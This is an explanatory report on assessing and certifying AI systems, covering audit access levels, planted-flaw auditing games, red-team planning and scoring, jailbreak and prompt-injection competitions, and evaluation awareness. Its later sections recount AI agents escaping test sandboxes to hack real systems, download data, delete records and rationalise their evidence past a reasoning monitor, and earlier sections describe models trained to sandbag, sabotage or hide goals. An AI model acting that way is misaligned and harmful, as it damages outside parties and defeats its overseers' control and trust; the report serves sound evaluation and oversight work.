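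Autischer and colleagues rebuilt the original software because nobody maintained it any longer. The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise with 54% accuracy, about twice what guessing would achieve. The original's documentation had reported little beyond accuracy. When the researchers examined the outputs, they found that the model's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, compared with the 25% that a model with no information would give each of the four emotions. Entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its confidence evenly, was 1.38 out of a maximum of 1.39 for four options. The training method may explain part of this, because it did not aim at scores that work as probabilities, but nobody could have used those scores to tell safe answers from doubtful ones.

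The fairness check failed at first because the photographs had no information on age, sex or race. Autischer and colleagues used software to estimate these, added a third collection of photographs and trained a much larger model. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the required minimum of 60%. It was 70% for women and 66% for men, but only 46% for people aged 70 and over. The largest gap between racial groups was just under eight percentage points. The team could not find more photographs of old people, who were not the installation's main audience, so they recorded the low accuracy for this group as a known limitation and judged the fairness criteria met.

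An outside assessor might have been stricter, because a self-assessor who decides which gaps are acceptable can accept the one she can't fix. Autischer and colleagues do say that the gap they accepted would have to be fixed before certification for other uses. They also counted the new model's higher confidence, 79%, as an improvement. If that figure covers the same images as the 68% accuracy, the model went from underconfident to overconfident. A better check would be whether answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

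Autischer and colleagues stress that their result does not establish legal conformity. Fraunhofer finished the catalogue before the EU finished the AI Act, and the catalogue is not a harmonised standard. A provider would also have to complete the Act's own procedure, including the quality management system and the signed declaration. Because the Act lists emotion recognition under biometrics, the provider will need a notified body unless the missing standards or common specifications arrive in time.

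### Finding a flaw that someone has planted

Autischer and colleagues could open up their model because they had built it. An outside assessor depends on what the provider allows. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three kinds of access:

- With black-box access, the assessor sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning.
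- With grey-box access, she also sees some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible words, or its activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes an input).
- With white-box access, she sees everything and can train the model further to find out how it changes.

Evaluators also need information about the model and time to examine it. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

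Researchers plant flaws in AI models to test whether auditors can find them without being told what they are. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue high marks from the scoring system used in training, rather than do what that system was meant to reward, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the flaw was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only black-box access did not.

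The result suggests that access helps, but the sample was only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the black-box team. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, which a later section discusses.

Repeating the game with people is hard because nobody can play again after learning the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for good statistics. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic had AI agents play it instead. A single agent found the flaw in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for inspecting the model's internals and searching its training data were key to success. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the figures may overstate the agents' ability.

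In a larger experiment from 2026, the most effective auditing tool was a black-box tool, which does not read the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could name ten suspected behaviours at the end of each run. Its list included the right one in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58% with the best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied passages for the target to continue. Tools that read internals helped with the models that were easiest to audit but slightly reduced success with models that had stronger training against confession.

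Deeper access to a model does not always help, at least when the investigator is a fairly weak AI that has trouble using it. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) argues that access to a model's internals does not by itself provide usable evidence, because an auditor must still connect what she finds to the claim she is checking. But the successful black-box tools in *AuditBench* also required more access than a customer usually has. They made the model continue raw text or begin its reply with words the investigator chose. An assessor may need the provider to enable these functions.

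Models that deliberately underperform in tests are even harder to assess. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to identify such models among harmless ones. The team misclassified most of the models, even when it could read their internals. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. An assessor who is allowed to retrain a model can therefore measure what it can do more easily than determine whether it was deliberately underperforming. The experiment involved only one team and a handful of models, so it can't show how often auditors would fail in practice.

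Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had more success with an easier task. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an AI agent sorted all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone identified only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations were almost always right, but it left out the clear cases when it summarised about 2,100 conversations in one report. The researcher found them by reading the most suspicious conversations directly, which is a good reason for any assessor to ask for individual incident records as well as monthly averages. The researcher worked for Anthropic, so the experiment tested an internal audit rather than an outside one.

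### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much access the auditor had and how much work the auditor did. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies. A level describes how sure the auditor is rather than how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

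| Level | Duration | Access | Example of a conclusion | What it cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with word probabilities; a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
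| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs; extensive internal records; staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; any process or relevant employee | Continuous monitoring shows no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
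| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed limits on training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues say the cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At both levels, the auditor can catch mistakes and sloppiness but would probably miss deliberate fraud.

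The levels are meant for companies with billions to spend, and few others could easily afford them. Even AAL-1 would cost the hypothetical supplier more than 1% of its €20 million annual turnover. A simpler product should take less work to audit, but the table's column on what an audit cannot detect would be useful on any certificate.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting intellectual property. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. An investigation at OpenAI in summer 2026 suggests that auditing practice was behind the schedule for AAL-2.

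In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved. According to Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that employs one of the three, their agreement covered only the agents' behaviour in the attack. It left out the agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May and the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

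The researchers had six days, far short of the months that AAL-2 requires, and they lacked access to the main model, which even AAL-1 includes. They did see internal records of the agents' reasoning that no ordinary customer could see. The case shows that a leading developer could still set narrow terms after a serious incident. It doesn't show that AAL-2 is impossible or that no company has allowed it, because the researchers were investigating one incident, not auditing a company. The methods for AAL-2 may well have been ready on time, but an auditor can do little with them in a week.

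### Trade secrets and how to protect them

Companies resist deeper access mainly because it could expose trade secrets and private data. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone who sees a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and design, and that an evaluator who works for several developers could carry know-how from one to another. Leaked details of a model's safeguards could also help attackers. However, refusing internal access doesn't avoid these risks. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders have used ordinary black-box access to extract training data and copy a model's abilities.

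Other industries have ways to show outsiders secret information while keeping it confidential. The assessor can read documents on the company's premises, on a company computer, with an account that expires when she leaves. She signs a non-disclosure agreement, and the system records every file she opens. Brundage and colleagues compare this to mergers, in which a "clean team" examines confidential papers but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. The company can also provide access to the model through an interface that returns selected internal readings while the weights stay on the company's servers.

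A secure enclave would go further. This protected hardware lets an assessor run tests on the company's model without either side seeing the other's material. Brundage and colleagues report that the non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in real use. For a large commercial model, on-site review is more realistic today.

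The evaluation group METR conducted its investigation at OpenAI through on-site review, and OpenAI had the right to redact anything non-public from the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report marked, according to the text reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Protecting secrets therefore seems to have kept little from the public in this case. The investigation's short time and narrow scope limited what the public could learn more than the redactions did, and trade secrecy doesn't obviously justify either limit.

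When assessors work on site, the company may be able to watch their tests and prepare for the next ones. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company cannot observe or influence. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

How much a company needs to reveal also depends on what the assessor wants to know. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the level of access to the model, the number of queries, and the size of the auditing network. In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries cut the error by 4 to 10 percentage points in most settings, while deeper access cut it by only 1 to 3.

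In another task, the auditor had to notice when a developer answered a query with the model's output for a different input. With only the model's yes-or-no answers, the auditor did no better than chance, no matter how many queries it made. Readings from inside the model helped considerably. Both tasks used small artificial models with five inputs, so the exact figures won't carry over to a large language model.

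In a third task, Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect false replies that researchers had instructed four real language models to give. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the model's hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer. But the score of an auditor with the most data and access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of falsehood that it had not trained on. An assessor therefore can't assume that a good detector for one fault will find others.

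In the hypothetical emergency-call system, the assessor could give up any claim to the weights and ask instead to run several thousand more test calls, which would reveal few secrets. The calls would let her measure whether the system scores fluent and non-fluent callers differently. If she suspects that the supplier is showing her scores from a different input, more calls may not help. She would need readings from inside the language model, which she has to request from the company that owns it.

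## What adversarial tests show

In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, the assessor deliberately tries to make the system fail, using hostile inputs or hard operating conditions that ordinary test calls don't cover. Unlike a fixed list of questions, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the method's main advantage, but warns that a team that finds no risks has not shown that the risks are low. Testers with little access or little time often miss faults.

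### Planning a test of the invented emergency-call system

The assessor first lists who might attack the system and what they would want. A caller might exaggerate to get an ambulance sooner, an abuser might want his victim's call to rank low, and a group might flood the line. She also lists the attacks she will not test, such as a break-in to the supplier's computers. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that every published test should declare its exclusions, because otherwise nobody can judge whether they matter.

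The assessor defines harm precisely enough that two people would count the same failures. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large study of attacks on chatbots. Some only asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. For ten prompts about political activities, a chatbot that complied would clearly have broken the developer's policy in only one case. A high attack success rate on such prompts is weak evidence of danger.

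An emergency-call system has to handle hostile callers and bad conditions that nobody causes on purpose, so the plan covers both. The thresholds here are invented.

| Condition | What the assessor does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile callers | Actors exaggerate minor injuries, or say things aimed at the software instead of the dispatcher | A minor case scores 80 or more, or an attacker lowers the score of a real emergency |
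| Noise | Mixes traffic, alarms or crying into recorded calls at rising volume | The score falls more than 10 points below that of the clean recording |
| Accents | Has speakers with different accents report the same emergencies | The share of life-threatening calls scoring 80 or more differs by over one point between accents |
| Overload | Sends five times the usual number of calls to a copy of the system | More than 0.1% of scores take longer than three seconds |
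| Lost connections | Cuts the line partway through a call | The dispatcher sees a low score instead of a warning that the call is incomplete |
| Failure of the language model | Blocks, delays or garbles the model's replies | The dispatcher sees an old or meaningless score without a warning |

Some of these tests are nearly conclusive. For example, a few dozen trials under different loads will usually show whether the supplier's software warns the dispatcher when the language model stops replying. Testing for differences between accents takes far more work. With separate calls for each accent, the assessor would need over 2,000 life-threatening calls per group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 99% to 98%. Testing with hostile callers is harder still, because there is no limit to what a person might say.

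Next the assessor fixes the configuration. She records the versions of the supplier's software and the language model, the model's randomness setting, and the speech-to-text program, and she tests them all together. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) criticises tests that reach a model only through a developer interface, since customers use a different product that may answer differently or apply its safeguards less consistently. If the supplier filters transcripts before the model reads them, testing the model alone could make the system look better or worse than it is.

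The assessor sets the number of testers, their hours and their maximum number of attempts before testing starts. Otherwise the supplier could press her to stop before any attack has succeeded, or she could continue until one does.

The testers begin with known attacks. These take little work to run, but the supplier may have trained the system to resist them, so the testers also need time to invent new ones. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* says that automated tools are good at searching for examples of a harm someone has already described, but that finding unlisted harms takes people from outside the developer's world. It calls for permanent funding for these people. In the emergency-call test, a retired dispatcher or a person with a speech impairment might think of a failure that a security specialist would miss.

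### Scoring the attempts

Attacks on the emergency-call system are fairly easy to score. The assessor can run each call with and without the attack, and count the attack as successful if, say, a sprained ankle rises from 20 to 80. With a chatbot, someone has to decide whether a reply is harmful, and testers often leave that decision to another AI model, known as a judge.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and applied eight scoring methods to identical outputs. The choice of method and cutoff changed the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker gets the forbidden result. In one comparison, it also changed which model looked more robust. The experiment covered only two models and two attacks, so it can't show how often rankings change, but a supplier free to choose a scoring method could pick one that makes its system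 look more robust.

An AI judge can be consistent and still be wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) used several methods to score 2,160 attempts by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools). An AI judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it was given the same attempt twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of attempts.

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look safer than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attackers succeed half the time against each system, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge raises more false alarms on one system and misses more real successes on the other. The remedy is to check a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand, separately for each system. A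 judge may also be lenient towards a model from the same company. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5 rated its own provider's answers about 11 percentage points more favourably than other judges did, after adjustment for its general leniency, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

Human experts may not agree any better. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI system's answers on mental health. Real differences between the answers explained only about 27% of the variation in ratings, and the experts disagreed most about the answers with the highest stakes. They held different views of what an AI should do, so clearer instructions might not have helped much. The assessor of the emergency-call system should find out how much the doctors on her panel agree before she treats their verdicts as the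 truth.

### Repair and retest

After scoring, the assessor reports the failures and the supplier repairs the system. The UK's AI Security Institute works this way with AI companies. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, says companies try to fix the problems and then report back.

A retest with the same attacks shows only that the supplier has blocked those attacks. If the testers found 40 wordings that worked, the assessor could disclose 20 to the supplier and keep 20 secret. If all 20 disclosed wordings fail after the repair but 12 of the secret ones still work, the supplier has blocked particular wordings without fixing the underlying weakness. The assessor should also add new attacks and repeat the ordinary test calls, because the repair can cause new errors. For example, a filter that marks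 down suspicious callers might also mark down someone who is confused after a stroke.

### The chance of at least one success

The result depends heavily on how often the attacker may try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 1%, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 99% in 500. Testers who make different numbers of attempts could therefore disagree about whether the same system is resistant.

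Chouldechova and colleagues found this confusion in published research. One study reported that its own attack succeeded on 89% of prompts and a rival attack on 31%. But the study gave its attack 392 responses per prompt and selected the most promising one, while the rival got a single response. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 undisguised prompts to one of the supposedly safer models 50 times each, at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 elaborate attacks in the earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge.

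The formula fails when attempts are not independent. With randomness switched off, repeating the same input a hundred times gives the same result as trying it once. Some goals are also much harder than others. VentureBeat reported results from Shade, an automated attack system made by the security company Gray Swan, against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The attacker probably succeeded quickly in the easy cases and failed in others even after a hundred attempts. When cases vary like this, the formula always overstates the average risk.

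The formula can instead understate what a patient attacker achieves, because a person who sees why one attempt failed will make the next one better. An assessor should therefore measure success at several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100, and use the formula only for rough estimates between those points.

### What a pass mark could be

One way to set a pass mark is to start from the harm people will tolerate. Suppose the dispatch centre expects a determined attacker to make up to 50 calls before someone notices, and accepts a 10% chance that at least one of them works. If the calls are independent, each can have at most a 0.21% chance of success. To be 95% confident that the system meets this limit, the assessor would need to make about 1,400 attempts as clever as the attacker's without a success.

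The pass mark could be zero failures where good design can rule them out. For example, a dispatcher should never see a low score because the line went dead. A mark based on effort may be more practical for open-ended attacks, such as requiring that three experienced testers each spend 40 hours without succeeding. This would give the dispatch centre a rough idea of how much effort an attack would take. But the result also depends on the testers' skill, so a supplier would have a reason to look for mediocre ones.

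Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to measure how strongly a clean result, in which the red team fails to break the system, indicates that the system is safe. The measure depends on how often the team would break an unsafe system and how often it would break an acceptably safe one. Suppose the assessor initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the two rates are 90% and 10%, a clean result lowers the chance that the system is unsafe from 50% to 10%. If the team would instead break 85% of acceptably safe systems, the chance falls only to 40%. If the team is so weak that it would break only 1% of either kind, the chance stays at 50%.

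These rates are illustrative, and as far as Kaur's paper shows, nobody has published such rates for real red teams. An assessor could estimate the more important rate by planting a weakness in the system, as in the experiments on hidden flaws, and giving the team the faulty version without warning. A team that misses the weakness should not certify any system.

Besides the result, the certificate should list the testers' number and experience, their hours, attempts and access, the configuration tested, and the kinds of attack they didn't try. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically once those assumptions no longer hold. For a system updated every month, the supplier could rerun the known attacks on each version, and the red team could test again whenever the language model changes.

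### Two public competitions

Public competitions test AI systems against very large attack efforts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 leading AI models, for prizes totalling $171,800. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools and a rule for the agent to follow. In one, a shopping assistant had information that its user was 14, and attackers had to get it to buy a gun. Automated judges scored the entries, and experts from the British and American government institutes heard appeals.

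The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 (roughly 3%) succeeded. Every model broke its rules in every kind of scenario. Attacks typed directly into the conversation succeeded in 5.7% of sessions on average, compared with 27.1% for attacks hidden in material that the agent read, such as a web page or a log file. For the emergency-call system, this suggests testing both the caller's words and anything else the system reads, such as notes on earlier calls from the same address.

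Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attempt made the model break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts succeeded in nearly all scenarios for most models. These attacks had already worked somewhere, so the figures don't measure how often an average attacker would succeed. But they show that an assessor with a good collection of old attacks can learn a lot quickly, particularly as attacks that beat the most robust models tended to work on weaker ones too.

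*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that covered only attacks hidden in outside material. To win, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept growing roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked, so these low rates are less reassuring than they look.

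Many of those successes were probably variations on the same few tricks, since the organisers removed only exact duplicates. The participants also knew more than most real attackers would, including the exact action they had to trigger and the conversation so far. But they had only one turn to succeed, and a real attacker might have several. The developers have since replaced most of these models, so the rates are out of date, but the gap between models tested in the same way is still informative. Neither competition found that more capable models were reliably harder to break.

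### How long the British testers need

The UK's AI Security Institute reports how long its expert red team needs to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting round a model's safety rules. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed for two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as about 10 minutes and 7 hours.

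The improvement was uneven. Davies reports times of about 5 hours for requests related to biological weapons but 10 minutes for other harmful content, which suggests that developers had protected the areas they worried about most. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. An emergency-call supplier therefore can't count on getting good protection by buying a more capable language model, and protection against questions about pathogens would not help a dispatcher.

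The AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. In May 2026, The Star reported that the Institute's team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. In February, the Institute had announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert work are a useful measure because they relate to what an attack costs, but that cost falls once somebody automates the work or shares the result. The times also come from one very skilled team. A less skilled team might have needed weeks, and a supplier could have presented that slower result as proof that its system was safe.

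### Whether another team would find the same faults

A dispatch centre that relies on a certificate assumes that another competent assessor would have reached a similar result. There is little direct evidence on whether assessors agree in this way. Most of the work from 2026 concerns AI testers, which researchers can run repeatedly under identical conditions.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) had several AI models each search the same software for security flaws twice, with the same instructions both times. Depending on the model, a single run found on average between 68% and 91% of the confirmed flaws that the two runs found combined. If two teams with different people, tools and habits did the search, their findings would presumably overlap less.

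An assessor can estimate how many faults testing has missed by hiring two teams and comparing what they find. Suppose each team finds 20 faults in the emergency-call system, and 10 are the same. Each team has found half of the other's faults, so each probably finds about half of all the faults. That implies around 40 faults in total, of which the teams have found 30 and missed 10. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same faults, which is likely. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to one specification, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. They also cite a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes.

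*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that changing the instructions given to automated attackers changed both their attacks and the harms they uncovered. A single run also proves little. After 400 runs of AI attackers against one fixed target, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of attacker and target. Even 30 runs are enough to detect only large differences, such as a success rate of 50% against one of 86%.

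Government institutes have tested AI systems together, but mainly to improve their methods. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three published joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes, the last in July 2025. In that exercise, institutes from Singapore, Kenya, France and elsewhere tested agents in nine languages, but the models' results were not the main interest (*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). The institutes of Singapore and South Korea later came closer to a real comparison. For *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), each built its own version of a test of whether agents leak private data during 12 routine tasks. But they planned the work together, and two assessors hired separately would have less in common. A proper trial would give several independent teams the same system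 with the same planted faults and compare their reports.

### Systems that recognise a test

An AI system may also behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions laboratories. A language model can do this without being programmed to, because its training data includes a great deal of text about AI tests and many test cases look artificial.

Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real work "evaluation awareness". Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* using 413 records of AI models taking tests and 333 records of models doing real work. They showed these to 12 models and asked each one up to five questions about every record, such as whether the person seemed to have a real problem to solve. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They calculated how often a randomly chosen test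 record scored higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1.

The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models tested each outscored the same company's older ones. All three companies have since released stronger models, which may well score higher.

Li and colleagues found some of the method's weaknesses themselves. Every model tended to classify conversations written by Claude models as real, so the mix of records in the collection can change the ranking. Questions that worked well on one model worked poorly on another. The figures also show only what a model can recognise when asked. A model might never check whether a conversation is real unless prompted, or it might conceal what it detects when asked.

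Evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that, in earlier studies, models that mentioned unprompted that they were being tested also refused more harmful requests and got better safety scores. Researchers have also changed how often models comply by altering the internal signals linked to recognition. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or deleting the statement "this is a test" in a model's reasoning had little effect on its answers, at least for models with public weights. Both findings could be true if the statement only reflects something that has already influenced the model. In that case, searching the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested would miss some of the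 problem.

Small details of the test setting can change the result. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) hid attacks in folders of program code. When a folder also contained a file of defensive security rules, the attack success rate fell from 25.7% to 10.2%. The rules may have reminded the agent to be careful, so this doesn't prove that it recognised a test. But if testers leave such a file in place and the customer has none, the test will understate the customer's risk. Agents can also work out far more about a test than testers expect. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had identified the Institute by name and pieced together part of its research history.

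*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a third-party evaluator declined to give a developer an alignment assessment (a judgement on whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) because the model so often stated that it was being tested. This was probably the right decision, because the evaluator could not tell whether the model's good behaviour would continue outside the test, and a certificate would have hidden that doubt.

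For the emergency-call system the danger is probably smaller, since training is less likely to teach a model to behave well just for tests if it scores calls than if it talks to the public. To check, the assessor could mix her scripted calls with recordings of real ones and ask the language model which are which. If it can tell them apart, she rewrites the scripts or uses more real recordings, and she publishes the recognition score next to the results, as Li and colleagues recommend. A certificate based on easily recognised tests describes only how the system behaves in tests, and only checks on live calls can show how it behaves in use.

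### Simulated attacks that reached real systems

A model that believes it is in a test may also behave worse, because it assumes nobody can get hurt. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The same outside partner had built all the tests. Each gave the model a fictional target and a secret to retrieve. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration error. None of the instructions listed the systems it was allowed to attack.

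In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account at a public software library, uploaded a malicious package, and used login details from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model decided it was inside a copy of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

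Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It later withdrew this explanation for Mythos 5. When its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model usually continued its attack, and only unmistakable evidence stopped it. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it finish the task. One of Anthropic's automated monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the incident because it also accepted that reasoning.

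Anthropic's pre-release tests of these models had not predicted any of this. Anthropic had never tried an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right, so Anthropic is unsure what the 30% rate implies about their behavior on real systems.

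Outside scrutiny helped reveal the extent of the problem. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and found three incidents. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic came across records that the search had missed, and only then found a fourth. METR is now investigating all four with wide access and at least eight weeks, compared with the six days its researchers had at OpenAI.

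Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the partner had isolated the tests as planned. The partner's assurance was wrong, and neither the instructions to the model nor the model's own judgement prevented the incidents. An assessor who runs dangerous tests must therefore verify the isolation herself. Before the test and at intervals during it, she can try to send data from inside the test environment to an outside computer she controls, and confirm that nothing arrives. A fixed technical barrier should block outside access, and a person who can stop the run should monitor it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends two boundaries, with the fixed controls and monitoring between them, and simulated versions of outside services for the AI system to use.

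An obviously sealed environment is less realistic and easier to recognise as a test. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on in 122 test runs with seven models, because a human attacker would have had it. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It then reported that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute is a government body with some of the most experienced testers in the world, so a small commercial assessor shouldn't assume that it would manage the risk better.

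The emergency-call tests need the same care, even though they don't test hacking skills. If the copy of the system is still linked to the dispatch centre, an actor simulating a heart attack could divert an ambulance from a real patient. The overload test could block the telephone lines that real callers use, or slow down the language model for the company's other customers. Before the first test call, the assessor should have the dispatch centre confirm that a score of 100 on the copy does not dispatch anyone.

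## What inspection of training data can find

An adversarial test finds a fault only if a tester tries the input that causes it. Some faults enter a system through its training data and stay hidden until a particular phrase appears, so an assessor may want to examine the data too. The hypothetical emergency-call system has two sets of training data. The supplier has, say, 200,000 recorded calls that its staff labelled by urgency. The language model's developer used a far larger collection, mostly text from the web, which neither the supplier nor the assessor has seen.

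Either collection can be contaminated in four ways, which call for different checks.

| Contamination | Example in the invented system | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Planted material | Someone adds calls that teach the system to give low scores whenever a caller names a certain street | Records of origin; searches for hidden triggers in the trained model |
| Illegal or dangerous material | The supplier used patients' medical records without permission | Lists of known bad files; automated filters; records of origin |
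| Plain error or bias | Staff mistook strokes for drunkenness when they labelled the calls | Random inspection |
| Leaked test questions | Some test calls are also in the training data | Searches of the data for test calls; fresh test questions |

### Errors that a random sample finds

Random inspection works well for common mistakes. The assessor draws 1,000 of the supplier's calls at random and has her panel of doctors relabel them without seeing the original labels. If the doctors disagree with 20 labels, she can be 95% confident that they would disagree with between about 1.2% and 3.1% of the labels in the whole collection. She would not need a larger sample even if the supplier had 200 million calls.

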